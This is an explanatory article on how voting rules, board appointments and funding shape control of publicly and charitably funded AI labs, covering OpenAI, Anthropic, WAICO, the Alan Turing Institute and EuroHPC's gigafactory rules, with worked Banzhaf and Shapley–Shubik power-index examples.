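# Voting rules and the concentration of control in publicly and charitably funded AI labs

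## What does it mean to control an AI lab, and who gets a vote?

An AI lab is an organisation that designs and trains artificial-intelligence models. Most large labs are private companies working for their shareholders. A smaller group has a stated public purpose and gets its money from governments, charities, or investors who knew about that purpose when they bought in. Public bodies also buy and run supercomputers that other people use to train models. Nearly all of these organisations settle disagreements over money, strategy and risk by a vote of directors, shareholders or governments. The voting rules are set out in a charter, a treaty or a contract, and they matter most when the people who paid for the organisation and the people it exists to serve want different things.

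### What a board does

Members of a company's board are called directors, and members of a charity's board are often called trustees. An intergovernmental organisation usually has a council of officials who represent their governments. The board leaves daily work to the staff. It appoints the chief executive, dismisses that person if it loses confidence in them, approves the budget and the largest commitments, and keeps the organisation to its purpose. Each director normally has one vote, but some people attend board meetings without a vote. For example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, in September 2026, and he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

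OpenAI is also the best-known case of a board using its power to dismiss a chief executive. Its nonprofit board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he then got the job back. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the episode set off the company's effort to restructure. The board used its formal power and still did not get its way, so a lab's charter does not always settle who is in charge.

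A board may also be able to stop a product. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee has twice formally requested a delay to a model. The models involved and the reasons for the requests are not public.

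### Voting on the board, choosing the board, changing the rules

Suppose a lab has a board of seven. A government that pays for the lab and holds one seat has one vote in seven on next year's budget. A foundation that appoints four of the seven directors has no vote on the budget, but if the directors keep ignoring its wishes, it can replace them when their terms end. Now suppose holders of two-thirds of the shares can rewrite the lab's charter. They can take away both the foundation's right to appoint directors and the government's seat in a single meeting.

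Control of an AI lab can mean voting on its board, choosing the board's members, or changing the voting rules, and people often confuse the three. Board members vote on current questions, while those who choose the board determine who will make decisions over the next few years. Anyone who can change the rules can take away either right. The amendment rule, which sets who can change the voting rules and by what majority, therefore deserves at least as much attention as the list of directors.

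All three appear in the memorandum that OpenAI signed in October 2025 with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises the state's charities. The company's directors vote on its business. The nonprofit's board alone appoints those directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, or to alter its charter in a way that singles out the nonprofit's special shares for worse treatment. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to losing its sole right of appointment. The notice allows time for scrutiny but doesn't give the Attorney General a vote, and the memorandum leaves the decision to give up the special shares with the nonprofit's board.

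Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, originally separated the power to choose the board from the power to change the rules. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes it as it stood in 2023. A trust of independent experts would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. But a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The lawyers call this a failsafe for stockholders, and counting board seats alone would not reveal it.

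### A nonprofit that controls a company

A nonprofit has no owners and may not pay out profits, so it cannot sell shares to raise money. It can, however, own or control a company that does. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

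The legal form changes what directors have to consider, but the shares determine who elects them. A company can issue several classes of shares, each with its own rights to votes or profits. The OpenAI Foundation holds the company's Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint directors. These are what lawyers call special shares, which matter for the particular right attached to them and have little or no economic value of their own. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company, though it held only about 26% of the equity as of October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation can control the board with a minority of the equity only because the charter allows it, so the rules for changing the charter matter a great deal.

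### An intergovernmental body

Governments create an intergovernmental body by treaty or, inside the European Union, by a regulation, as the EU did for EuroHPC, its joint body for buying and running supercomputers. A country that joins and accepts the obligations of membership is a member state. Brazil, for example, is a member state of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the newest such body in AI. Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) listed 37 members by early August, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. A Russian news item, Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, counts 38 signatories and gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect. WAICO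 works on training, technical cooperation and common standards, and is not a lab.

It does show how a treaty body divides votes. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) goes through the agreement article by article. Decisions belong to a Council of all the member states, which can act only if two-thirds of them attend (a quorum). The Council first seeks consensus, meaning that no member objects. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 29 members the quorum is 20, and if all 20 vote, 14 of them carry the motion, so fewer than half the members can bind the rest. (Magliveras says 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3.)

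The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, and Magliveras points out that with three members the quorum would be two. One government could then decide alone, but only if the other one present abstained.

Contributing money to WAICO does not give anyone extra votes. Each member state pays an annual contribution on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and the Council may adjust it for a country's ability to pay. Companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes.

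### An institute that lives on grants

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity with no shareholders. Its income was £45 million in the year to March 2024, and Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* reports that most of it came from the government. A joint venture agreement gave the institute's founding universities veto rights, according to the careers site AcademicJobs.

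The veto rights ended after the institute's main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), made a new governance structure a condition of funding. EPSRC, a public research council, convened an expert panel in 2023 to review the institute. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) set four conditions for further core funding, which pays for rent, management and basic operations. One was a revised governance structure, because the panel thought the existing one stopped the institute from acting for the whole country. The panel recommended at least £15 million a year if the institute met the conditions. The institute rewrote its constitutional documents with its founding universities' agreement, and the Alan Turing Institute (2024) reported an award of £100 million over five years.

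Attention then moved from the institute's structure to its research strategy, which covered health, the environment, and defence and national security. In 2025 employees alleged that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had threatened to withdraw funding unless the institute did more on defence. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that the institute agreed to the government's demand that August. UK Research and Innovation, the agency to which EPSRC belongs, later reviewed the institute. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* called for a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC. On 30 November 2026 Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that an academic review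 had found the institute on the right trajectory.

Employees and the government give conflicting accounts of the threat, but the demand and the institute's reply are public. The government's leverage throughout was its grant. A funder that can withhold next year's money has influence over an organisation's mission, however its constitution allocates board seats.

### Kinds of majority

A lab also needs a rule for how many votes it takes to pass a decision. The table lists the common rules. Apart from the OpenAI case, the examples come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey that its writer calls rough, though these particular rules are well known.

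| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes cast | Ordinary resolutions of the UN General Assembly |
| Supermajority | A threshold above half | The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in crisis, needs 85% of votes to amend its founding agreement |
| Double majority | A decision must win two counts at once | Most EU laws need 55% of member states, together holding 65% of the EU's population |
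| Veto | One member or body can block a decision alone | Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Reserved matter | A decision that needs the consent of a named body or class of members | A sale of OpenAI's material assets, which needs the Foundation's written approval |

Choosing among these rules means trading off decision costs against exploitation costs, a distinction Forethought takes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to assemble enough votes. Exploitation costs are what outvoted members suffer. Raising the threshold makes decisions slower but leaves fewer members on the losing side.

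Unanimity gives every member a veto, and consensus works in much the same way. Van den Bossche describes a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in which 126 members, more than three-quarters of the membership, wanted to add an agreement on investment to the organisation's rulebook. Ninety of them were developing countries. One member, whose grievances had nothing to do with the agreement, blocked it.

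### Who pays, and who benefits

The people and governments that fund labs like these want votes in return, partly to protect their money and partly because they could spend it elsewhere. The people a lab is meant to serve usually contribute no money, so they have no say if votes are allocated by contribution. But allocating votes another way may deter the largest funders.

Funder-weighted voting, which gives each funder votes in proportion to what it has contributed or committed, is the simplest way to satisfy funders. Investor-weighted voting applies the same idea to shareholders, whose votes depend on the number and class of their shares. The main alternative is one member, one vote. Forethought reports that among 266 international organisations in the decades after the Second World War, about 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Weighted voting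 is common in development banks, where members contribute capital and care what happens to it. According to Forethought, weighted voting makes powerful states more willing to join, exposes weaker ones to exploitation, and is associated with lower compliance.

Refusing weighted voting can also drive members away. The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the deep ocean floor, refused it and, on Forethought's tentative reading, lost the United States as a member as a result. But a small share of the votes does not always deter smaller contributors. The UK and the Netherlands both joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which weights votes by contribution, with about 3% and 1% of the votes.

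Equal votes do not guarantee equal influence either. China has one vote in WAICO's Council, like every other member, but it proposed and hosts the organization, and most other members have limited AI capabilities. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be genuine pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

When a lab's beneficiaries are the public at large, there may be nobody to give a vote to. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Under Delaware law, the state's Attorney General represents them, and used that role in 2025 to secure commitments before agreeing not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. Other designs rely on a duty written into the charter, or on a body that picks directors on the public's behalf. These substitutes for a vote work only if someone is willing to enforce them.

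### Where the evidence comes from

Few publicly funded bodies train frontier models, the most capable of their day. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, comes closer than most. It long relied on grants and on philanthropy from the estate of the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, as GeekWire reports, and it publishes its models openly. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million to its current five-year project, and the chipmaker Nvidia is contributing $77 million. Ai2 announced in *Open by design* (May 2026) that the project's computing systems were coming online. By comparison, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, though a stake is only loosely comparable to a budget. George Williamson, who heads the Alan Turing Institute, thinks Britain is unlikely to match the largest labs' funding and should build smaller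 models that it owns, according to UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*.

Much of the evidence on voting and control therefore comes from public computing bodies such as EuroHPC, the company structures of OpenAI and Anthropic, and older treaty organisations such as the IMF and the satellite operator Intelsat. None is fully comparable to a government-funded lab. A computing body shares out machine time and rarely has to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI and Anthropic are not government-funded, and their investors can sell their shares, whereas a member state cannot sell its seat. But the two companies are the best-documented tests of whether the people responsible for a public mission can keep control once investors put in money. The treaty organisations have decades of records showing how votes changed as funding shifted, which no AI organisation has yet.

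## Why is a share of the votes not the same as a share of the power?

Suppose a lab weights votes by funding and has four funders, with 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the votes. If motions pass by simple majority, the three smaller funders have equal power, even though the 25% funder has put in two-thirds more money than the 15% funder. The 40% funder can pass a motion with the support of any one of them, and they can pass one without it only if all three agree.

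Vote share is a poor guide to voting power, which is how often a member's vote can change the result. Specialists measure voting power with formulas called power indices, two of which are standard.

### The Banzhaf index

John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, developed his index in the 1960s, when US courts were deciding whether counties could give their local representatives unequal numbers of votes. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, defines a voter's power as the fraction of all possible combinations of yes and no votes in which that voter could reverse the result by switching sides while all other votes stay the same.

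In the four-funder lab, the other three funders can vote in eight different ways. If all three vote yes, they have 60% and the motion passes whatever the 40% funder does, and if all three vote no, it fails. The 40% funder decides the other six cases, so its power is six-eighths, or 75%. The 15% funder decides only two of its eight cases, when the 40% funder alone is in favour and when the 25% and 20% funders are in favour and the 40% funder is against. The 25% and 20% funders also decide two cases each, so each of the three smaller funders has a power of 25%. Analysts usually rescale these figures to add up to 100%, which gives 50% to the largest funder and 16.7% to each of the others.

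In 1964 the six districts of Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes on the county's board, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest districts could pass a motion, and no motion could pass without two of them, so the other three districts had no power despite holding 25 of the 115 votes. Banzhaf reports that New York's highest court later rejected two other counties' voting plans because nobody had run this kind of analysis on them.

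### The Shapley–Shubik index

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik had already proposed a different measure in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They warned that a voting system's mathematics can hide a bias that its designers never intended. Their index is based on every possible order in which members could come out, one at a time, in support of a motion. In each order, the member whose support brings the total up to the threshold is pivotal. A member's power is the share of orders in which that member is pivotal.

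Four funders can line up in 24 orders. The 40% funder is pivotal whenever it comes second or third, which happens in 12 of them, and each of the others is pivotal in four, so the shares of power are again 50% and 16.7%. The two indices often agree, but Dubey and Shapley stress in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* that they are comparable, not equivalent. Changing the voting threshold can make them give different results.

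### What a two-thirds rule changes

If motions need two-thirds of the votes, the 40% funder has a veto, because the three smaller funders together have only 60% and can no longer pass anything on their own. A member has a veto whenever the other members' combined votes fall short of the threshold. A member therefore needs more than a third of the votes for a veto under a two-thirds rule, and more than 15% under an 85% rule.

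| Share of the votes | Power under a simple majority (both indices) | Power under two-thirds (Banzhaf) | Power under two-thirds (Shapley–Shubik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 25% | 16.7% | 20% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 20% | 16.7% |
| 15% | 16.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

It looks odd that the funder with a new veto has lost power on one index and gained none on the other. The formulas, which Mayer (2018) sets out in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, explain it. Both look at every group of other members that would lose without member *i* and win with it. If the body has *n* members and the group has *s*, the weights are:

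- Banzhaf: 1 / 2^(n−1) for every group
- Shapley–Shubik: s! (n−s−1)! / n!

To measure one funder's power among four, the Banzhaf index gives every possible group of the other three a weight of 1/8. The Shapley–Shubik index gives 1/12 to a group of one or two, and 1/4 to an empty group or a group of all three. Under the two-thirds rule, the 40% funder decides the outcome for each of the three possible pairs and for the full trio. Its Banzhaf score therefore falls from 6/8 to 4/8, while the smaller funders stay at 2/8 each. The 40% funder's Shapley–Shubik score is still 1/2 (3/12 + 1/4).

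The two indices differ because they assume different chances that the other three funders will all oppose the largest one. Banzhaf's index treats each funder's vote as a coin toss, which makes the chance one in eight. Shapley–Shubik's treats every number of supporters as equally likely, which makes it one in four, and that fits better if funders' opinions tend to move together. The rescaled percentages also don't show that the largest funder can now block any motion but needs two allies, rather than one, to pass it.

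### From 49% to 51%

Now go back to a simple majority and let the largest funder's share grow. Between 40% and 49% its power doesn't change. It still needs one ally, and the other three can still outvote it together. At exactly 50% it gains a veto, and its power rises to 70% on Banzhaf's index and 75% on Shapley–Shubik's. At 51% it has all the power and the others have none, although they still provide 49% of the money. Nine extra points bought nothing, and the next two bought the lab. (The satellite organisation Intelsat, where the United States began with more than half of the votes, dealt with this by requiring some additional votes for its main decisions.)

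The power of small funders also depends on how many large ones there are. Shapley and Shubik found that when two large holders are the same size, small holders have more power per share than the large ones. In a lab whose votes are split 40/40/20, any two funders make a majority, so the 20% funder has a third of the power. Shapley and Shubik thought such situations highly unstable. Either large funder could take complete control by buying out the small one.

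### Luxembourg's vote

The textbook example of a worthless vote comes from the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. From 1958 its Council of Ministers gave four votes each to West Germany, France and Italy, two each to Belgium and the Netherlands, and one to Luxembourg. A decision took 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had a quarter of West Germany's votes despite having a tiny fraction of its population, but its vote could never change the outcome. Every other country had an even number of votes, as the online explainer *Voting power* points out, so the others could never reach exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. Adding a second member with a single vote would have given Luxembourg some power, even though it would have reduced Luxembourg's share of the votes.

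Mayer shows that the textbook version is incomplete, because the 12-vote rule applied on its own only when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Other weighted votes also needed the approval of four of the six countries. West Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes but were only three countries, so Luxembourg could decide the matter if Belgium and the Netherlands were opposed. Every country also had a veto until the end of 1965, and a compromise in January 1966 gave each an informal one where vital national interests were at stake. Luxembourg's vote was therefore formally worthless only on some questions and for some of the time. The four-country condition and the vetoes gave it power that a list of vote shares doesn't show.

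### Electing a board

Shareholders usually elect the board, so the method of election matters as much as the threshold. Under straight voting, each share carries one vote for each vacant seat, and a shareholder can't cast more than one vote per share for any candidate. In a company with 100 shares and seven seats to fill, a holder of 51 shares can give 51 votes to each of seven candidates. The holder of the other 49 can't give any candidate more than 49 votes, so the majority holder fills all seven seats.

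Cumulative voting lets shareholders concentrate their votes on fewer candidates. If seven seats are open and the shares are split 51 to 49, the majority has 51 × 7 = 357 votes to distribute as it likes, and the minority has 343. To be certain of *k* seats out of *D*, a shareholder needs more than *k*/(*D* + 1) of the shares. With seven seats, that means more than 12.5% for one seat, 37.5% for three and 50% for four, so the majority gets four seats and the minority three if both distribute their votes optimally. If the majority instead spreads its votes evenly over seven candidates, each gets 51, and the minority can win six seats by giving 57 votes to each of six candidates.

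In the 40/25/20/15 lab, cumulative voting guarantees three seats to the largest funder and one to each of the others, with the last seat depending on tactics. Under straight voting, the 15% funder could end up with no seat. But shareholders can't always use cumulative voting. Some US states allow it unless a company's charter rules it out, while others give shareholders no general right to it, as in the Maine Legislature's *Voting for directors; cumulative voting*.

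On a seven-member board, a minority's three directors can ask questions, see the accounts and object to a decision before the board makes it. But if the other four vote together, the three lose every ordinary vote.

### Why not make everyone agree?

Under a unanimity rule, each of the four funders would have a quarter of the power on both indices, however much it had paid. The objection is that a higher threshold raises decision costs, though it lowers exploitation costs. Posner and Sykes (2014) set out this trade-off in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*.

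A motion might give the 40% and 15% funders $10 million each in computing time and cost the other two $15 million each. The group would lose $10 million overall, but the motion would pass under a simple majority with 55% of the votes. A two-thirds rule would stop it. Another motion might cost the 40% funder $5 million and bring each of the others $10 million. The group would gain $25 million overall, and the motion would pass under a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, the 40% funder could block it until the others paid compensation, and could demand more than the $5 million it would lose. Posner and Sykes, in passages quoted in *lit review of some international organisations*, add that under unanimity a member can hold out for a payment even when it would gain from the motion.

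A body can set different thresholds for different decisions. The Council of the International Seabed Authority needs a simple majority on procedure, two-thirds of its members plus a majority in each of its blocs of states on most other matters, and unanimity to distribute the benefits of mining. Posner and Sykes see a logic in these rules, because the more a decision is purely about dividing up money, the greater the danger of exploitation and the less the members lose through deadlock. They also expect groups of similar members to settle for lower thresholds, since such members have less to fear from one another. They regard all the existing systems as unsatisfactory, and in theory prefer quadratic voting, in which extra votes on an issue cost progressively more.

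For an AI lab, the wording of the motion matters too, because a high threshold favors whatever happens if the motion fails. A funder with 40% of the votes can block a model's release if releasing it takes two-thirds of the votes, or block a delay if delaying the release takes two-thirds.

Maggi and Morelli give a different reason for unanimity in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. Nobody can force a sovereign country to carry out a decision it voted against, so in their model unanimity is often the best available rule. Funders of a lab can be in a similar position. An outvoted government may not pay next year's contribution, and lowering the voting threshold does not solve that problem.

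### What the indices leave out

Both indices depend on assumptions about how people vote. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi object that real election results don't behave as if voters were tossing coins. Banzhaf had anticipated part of this objection. He replied that his index measures the power built into the rules and doesn't predict who will win a particular election, just as engineers rate a rope by the load at which it breaks, although most loads are lighter. The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Mayer quotes, likewise called measures of this kind "indicators, not predictions." Banzhaf's answer seems good for anyone drafting a lab's charter, who can't know which funders will fall out in ten years, but it is a weak one for anyone trying to predict next month's vote.

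Alliances can change the figures a great deal. If the 25% and 15% funders in the lab agree always to vote together, the votes split 40/40/20, and under simple majority each side has a third of the power. The two allies gain nothing, because they already had a third between them. The 20% funder's power doubles without any action on its part, and the largest funder's falls from a half to a third. If all three smaller funders unite, they control the lab.

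The calculation can include alliances when they are known. Luxembourg had a long-standing economic union with Belgium and the Netherlands, and Mayer calculated that if the three settled their position by internal majority and then cast their five votes together, Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik power would rise from zero to 10%, the same as that of each of its partners. Mayer also notes that the power to make proposals matters. In some bargaining models, even a member whose vote never affects the outcome has influence if it might get to propose the plan, because the others have to discuss it and may accept it to save time. A lab's managers, who draft most of what its board votes on, have this advantage without holding any votes.

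Power indices are hardest to apply to bodies that rarely vote. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, reports that the UN General Assembly adopts about three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote. The IMF and the World Bank also work mostly by consensus. Lockwood Payton argues that the voting rules still matter because governments bargain in "the shadow of the vote", knowing roughly what would happen if somebody called one. On this account, governments that expect to lose votes press for consensus. Informal influence also matters, since the largest states tend to get more of what they want than their votes alone would explain. Even so, Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, thinks consensus works in these bodies partly because the formal rules protect members' vital interests if it breaks down. A single dissenter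 can force a vote, in which the formal weights apply.

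## How are votes divided in Europe's publicly funded AI computing body?

EuroHPC, like the IMF and the World Bank, holds formal votes only when consensus fails. The EU and a group of European countries jointly fund it to buy supercomputers, place them in member states and share out time on them. Each country has one representative on EuroHPC's Governing Board, and the European Commission has one who votes for the EU, which the rules call "the Union". The statutes in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) require the representatives to make every effort to agree before they vote.

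EuroHPC governs computing capacity, not a lab's research. It gives some research grants, but its board doesn't decide how to test an AI model or whether to release it, as the board of a proposed international lab, or "CERN for AI", might have to. It comes closest to such decisions when it sets the terms for using the EU's share of machine time, some of which projects building open frontier models can use for free.

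### What a gigafactory is, and who pays

EuroHPC had no legal basis for supporting the largest AI data centres until January 2026, when the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). The regulation lets EuroHPC support "AI gigafactories", sites big enough to develop very large AI models and then run them for users. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set the minimum size at the equivalent of 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a medium-scale site and 100,000 for a large one. JUPITER, the most powerful of Europe's existing AI sites, has about 24,000.

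The Union may pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment. One or more states must at least match that, and a consortium, usually led by companies, pays for everything else, including running costs. In the current tender, the Union and the states contribute by ordering computing time in advance and paying for it over five years. EuroHPC expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion and describes the public role as that of a "strategic anchor customer".

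### The Union's half and the states' half

The Union always holds 50% of the votes and must cast them as a block. The states hold the other 50%, and how they divide it depends on the decision.

| Decision | How the states divide their 50% | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, such as the staff budget, the executive director and new members | Equally among all participating states | The Union, plus at least half of the states' votes |
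| Gigafactory strategy, calls for bids and the choice of winners | Among EU member states only, by a double majority | The Union, plus 55% of member states with 65% of their population |
| Matters related to a gigafactory's public governance body | In proportion to the money each state has committed to that gigafactory | 75% of all votes |

The Union has a veto in every row of the table, because the states together hold only 50% of the votes, but it can't pass anything alone. Its share of the votes doesn't depend on how much it pays. The 2021 regulation allows the other members to supply up to 75% of EuroHPC's budget commitments, so the Union could contribute a quarter of the money and still cast half of the votes. Votes are weighted by funding only among the states, and only for decisions about particular machines.

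In administrative votes, absent states still count in the total, so staying away has the same effect as voting against. If the members are the 29 countries that the 2021 statutes list without conditions, the Union needs 15 of them to vote with it.

Votes on the winning consortia don't depend on financial contributions. When the tender opened, 18 member states had signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The other nine can also vote on the choice. The 18 have about 85% of the EU's population, so they and the Commission can approve a choice if they agree, but a few large states can block it. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the population, so the other 24 states fall well short of 65%. In the Council of the EU, which uses the same two percentages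 for most laws, three states can't block a decision that all the others support, because a blocking minority needs at least four. EuroHPC's statutes don't include that condition.

EuroHPC already had a money-weighted rule for its ordinary supercomputers, which covers more decisions than the one for gigafactories. States that help pay for a supercomputer vote in proportion to their contributions on the calls for tenders, the winning tenders, and whether to sell or scrap the machine. Contributions in kind also earn votes if an independent expert or auditor has certified them in advance. For gigafactories, winners are instead chosen under the population rule, and only committed money counts in money-weighted votes. National governments adjusted the voting rules while negotiating the Commission's draft, and no delegation objected to the compromise text, according to a note on the Council of the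 EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025).

### When votes follow the money

If States A, B and C back a gigafactory and commit 60%, 30% and 10% of the states' money, they divide the states' 50 points in the same proportions, so A has 30 points, B has 15 and C has 5.

| Who votes in favour | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Union and A | 80 | Passes |
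| The Union, B and C | 70 | Fails |
| A, B and C | 50 | Fails |

A proposal passes if the Union and A both vote for it, and fails otherwise. B and C have contributed 40% of the states' money, but their votes can never change a result. On both the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices, the Union and A each have half the power, and B and C have none.

The same thing happens whenever one state commits more than half of the states' money. A group of states that has committed *s*% of that money holds *s*/2% of all the votes, so with the Union it has 50 + *s*/2%. This reaches 75% when *s* is 50, so meeting the 75% threshold takes the Union plus states that have committed at least half of the states' money. A state with more than half meets that condition by itself, and the others can't meet it without that state.

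The tender specifications include an example in which two states share the cost of a large gigafactory. In the first phase, the Union pays €200 million, one state pays €120 million and the other pays €80 million. EuroHPC uses the example to show that states can pool their contributions, and does not discuss votes. Under the voting rule, the €120 million state gets 30 points and the €80 million state gets 20. The Union and the larger payer have 80 points together, which is enough to pass a decision, but the Union and the smaller payer have 70, which is not. The smaller payer's vote therefore never changes the outcome. If each state paid €100 million, the Union could pass a decision with either of them, so neither would have a veto.

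Some governments are preparing joint bids of this kind. bne IntelliNews's *Lithuania and Poland to jointly develop European AI gigafactory* (2026) reported in July that the two governments had submitted a joint proposal. Unless they commit exactly equal sums, the one that commits less will have no power in these votes. Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain, which would raise the same problem.

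Small funders have more influence when no state pays more than half of the states' share. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a planned gigafactory with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. If those four governments split the states' share 40/25/20/15 (an invented split), they would be in the same position as the imaginary lab's four funders under a simple majority, except that any winning group would also need the Union. If only one state pays, it has all 50 of the states' points, so it and the Union each have a veto.

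A state without any voting power has no say over what happens to the site, but it still gets the computing time it paid for, because the regulation makes each public funder's access time proportional to its contribution.

Voting power could also shift during the project. The Union's contribution to a large gigafactory could rise by up to €800 million in a second phase, and the states would have to match the increase. In the tender's example, the state that paid €80 million might commit €450 million of the new money and its partner €350 million. If the board combined the two phases, the totals would be €530 million and €470 million, and the state that previously had no power would share control with the Union.

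### What the public funders must approve

Each gigafactory will have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that fund it. The consortium keeps its autonomy in managing and operating the site, but it needs the body's approval in advance for three reserved matters:

- access agreements with entities from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests or security
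- substantial changes to the site's legal or financial structure or control, such as a new ultimate owner or moving critical assets out of the EU
- a significant change in its strategic purpose

The money-weighted formula may not govern these approvals directly. It covers the Governing Board's decisions "related to" the public governance body, but the regulation leaves the body's composition and working arrangements to a hosting agreement between EuroHPC and the consortium's lead member. That agreement could give small funders a veto or copy the formula. If it copies the formula, the Union and State A could together approve a sale to a new owner over the objections of B and C, and either the Union or A could block a sale alone.

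In a letter to the Governing Board published in March, the European AI Forum (EAIF, 2026) called for prior approval of any computing capacity that goes to non-EU entities, not only in cases that might raise concerns. It worried most about "hyperscale" providers, the giant cloud companies. The July tender partly meets this demand by applying user screening to the whole site, including capacity that a cloud company resells, but it exempts the services that cloud companies run there from the site's other sovereignty conditions. Open Future's critical essay *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public money as guaranteed demand for sites that are meant to run on market lines under the tender.

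The tender also requires each consortium's lead member to be under EU control, and defines control broadly. Control can come from majority ownership, golden shares, veto rights, the make-up of the board, or commercial or financial links that give decisive influence. A lead member could therefore fail the test if a non-EU investor held a small stake and a veto.

### Members without votes

Two industry associations, one for high-performance computing and one for data, AI and robotics, are private members of EuroHPC. Their chairs can attend Governing Board meetings and join the discussions, but they can't vote. The companies in a gigafactory consortium run the site and are likely to supply most of the money for it, but they have no votes on the board either.

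If a state fails to pay what it has committed, EuroHPC's executive director sets a deadline for payment. If the state misses it, its voting rights are suspended until it pays, and the director calls a board meeting to decide whether to expel it or take other measures. The other members don't have to cover the shortfall. The clause leaves unclear whether suspended votes still count towards "all votes". If they do, and State A defaults, the Union, B and C would have only 70 points and could pass nothing until A paid.

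The states' money-weighted votes lapse when a gigafactory's publicly owned part is transferred, sold or closed, or when the contract for computing time expires. The regulation sets a minimum of five years.

The Governing Board can't change any of these rules. It can ask the Commission to propose an amendment, but the Council of the EU decides. Norway and Iceland, which belong to EuroHPC but not to the EU, can vote on EuroHPC's administration but not on changes to these rules.

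### Where the tender stands

Member states' main complaint about the rules was the timing. According to a statement that the Council of the EU (2026) published in January, as it adopted the regulation, governments had to make binding commitments within weeks without having seen drafts of the joint procurement agreement, the call or the hosting agreement. The hosting agreement determines how the public governance body works, so states were deciding how much to pay before they knew what say they would get.

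EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026, with a model contract attached, for up to four medium-scale gigafactories and three large ones. No bids had arrived by late October, when EuroHPC moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called that first delay very regrettable, but pointed out that several countries and companies must cooperate on projects worth billions.

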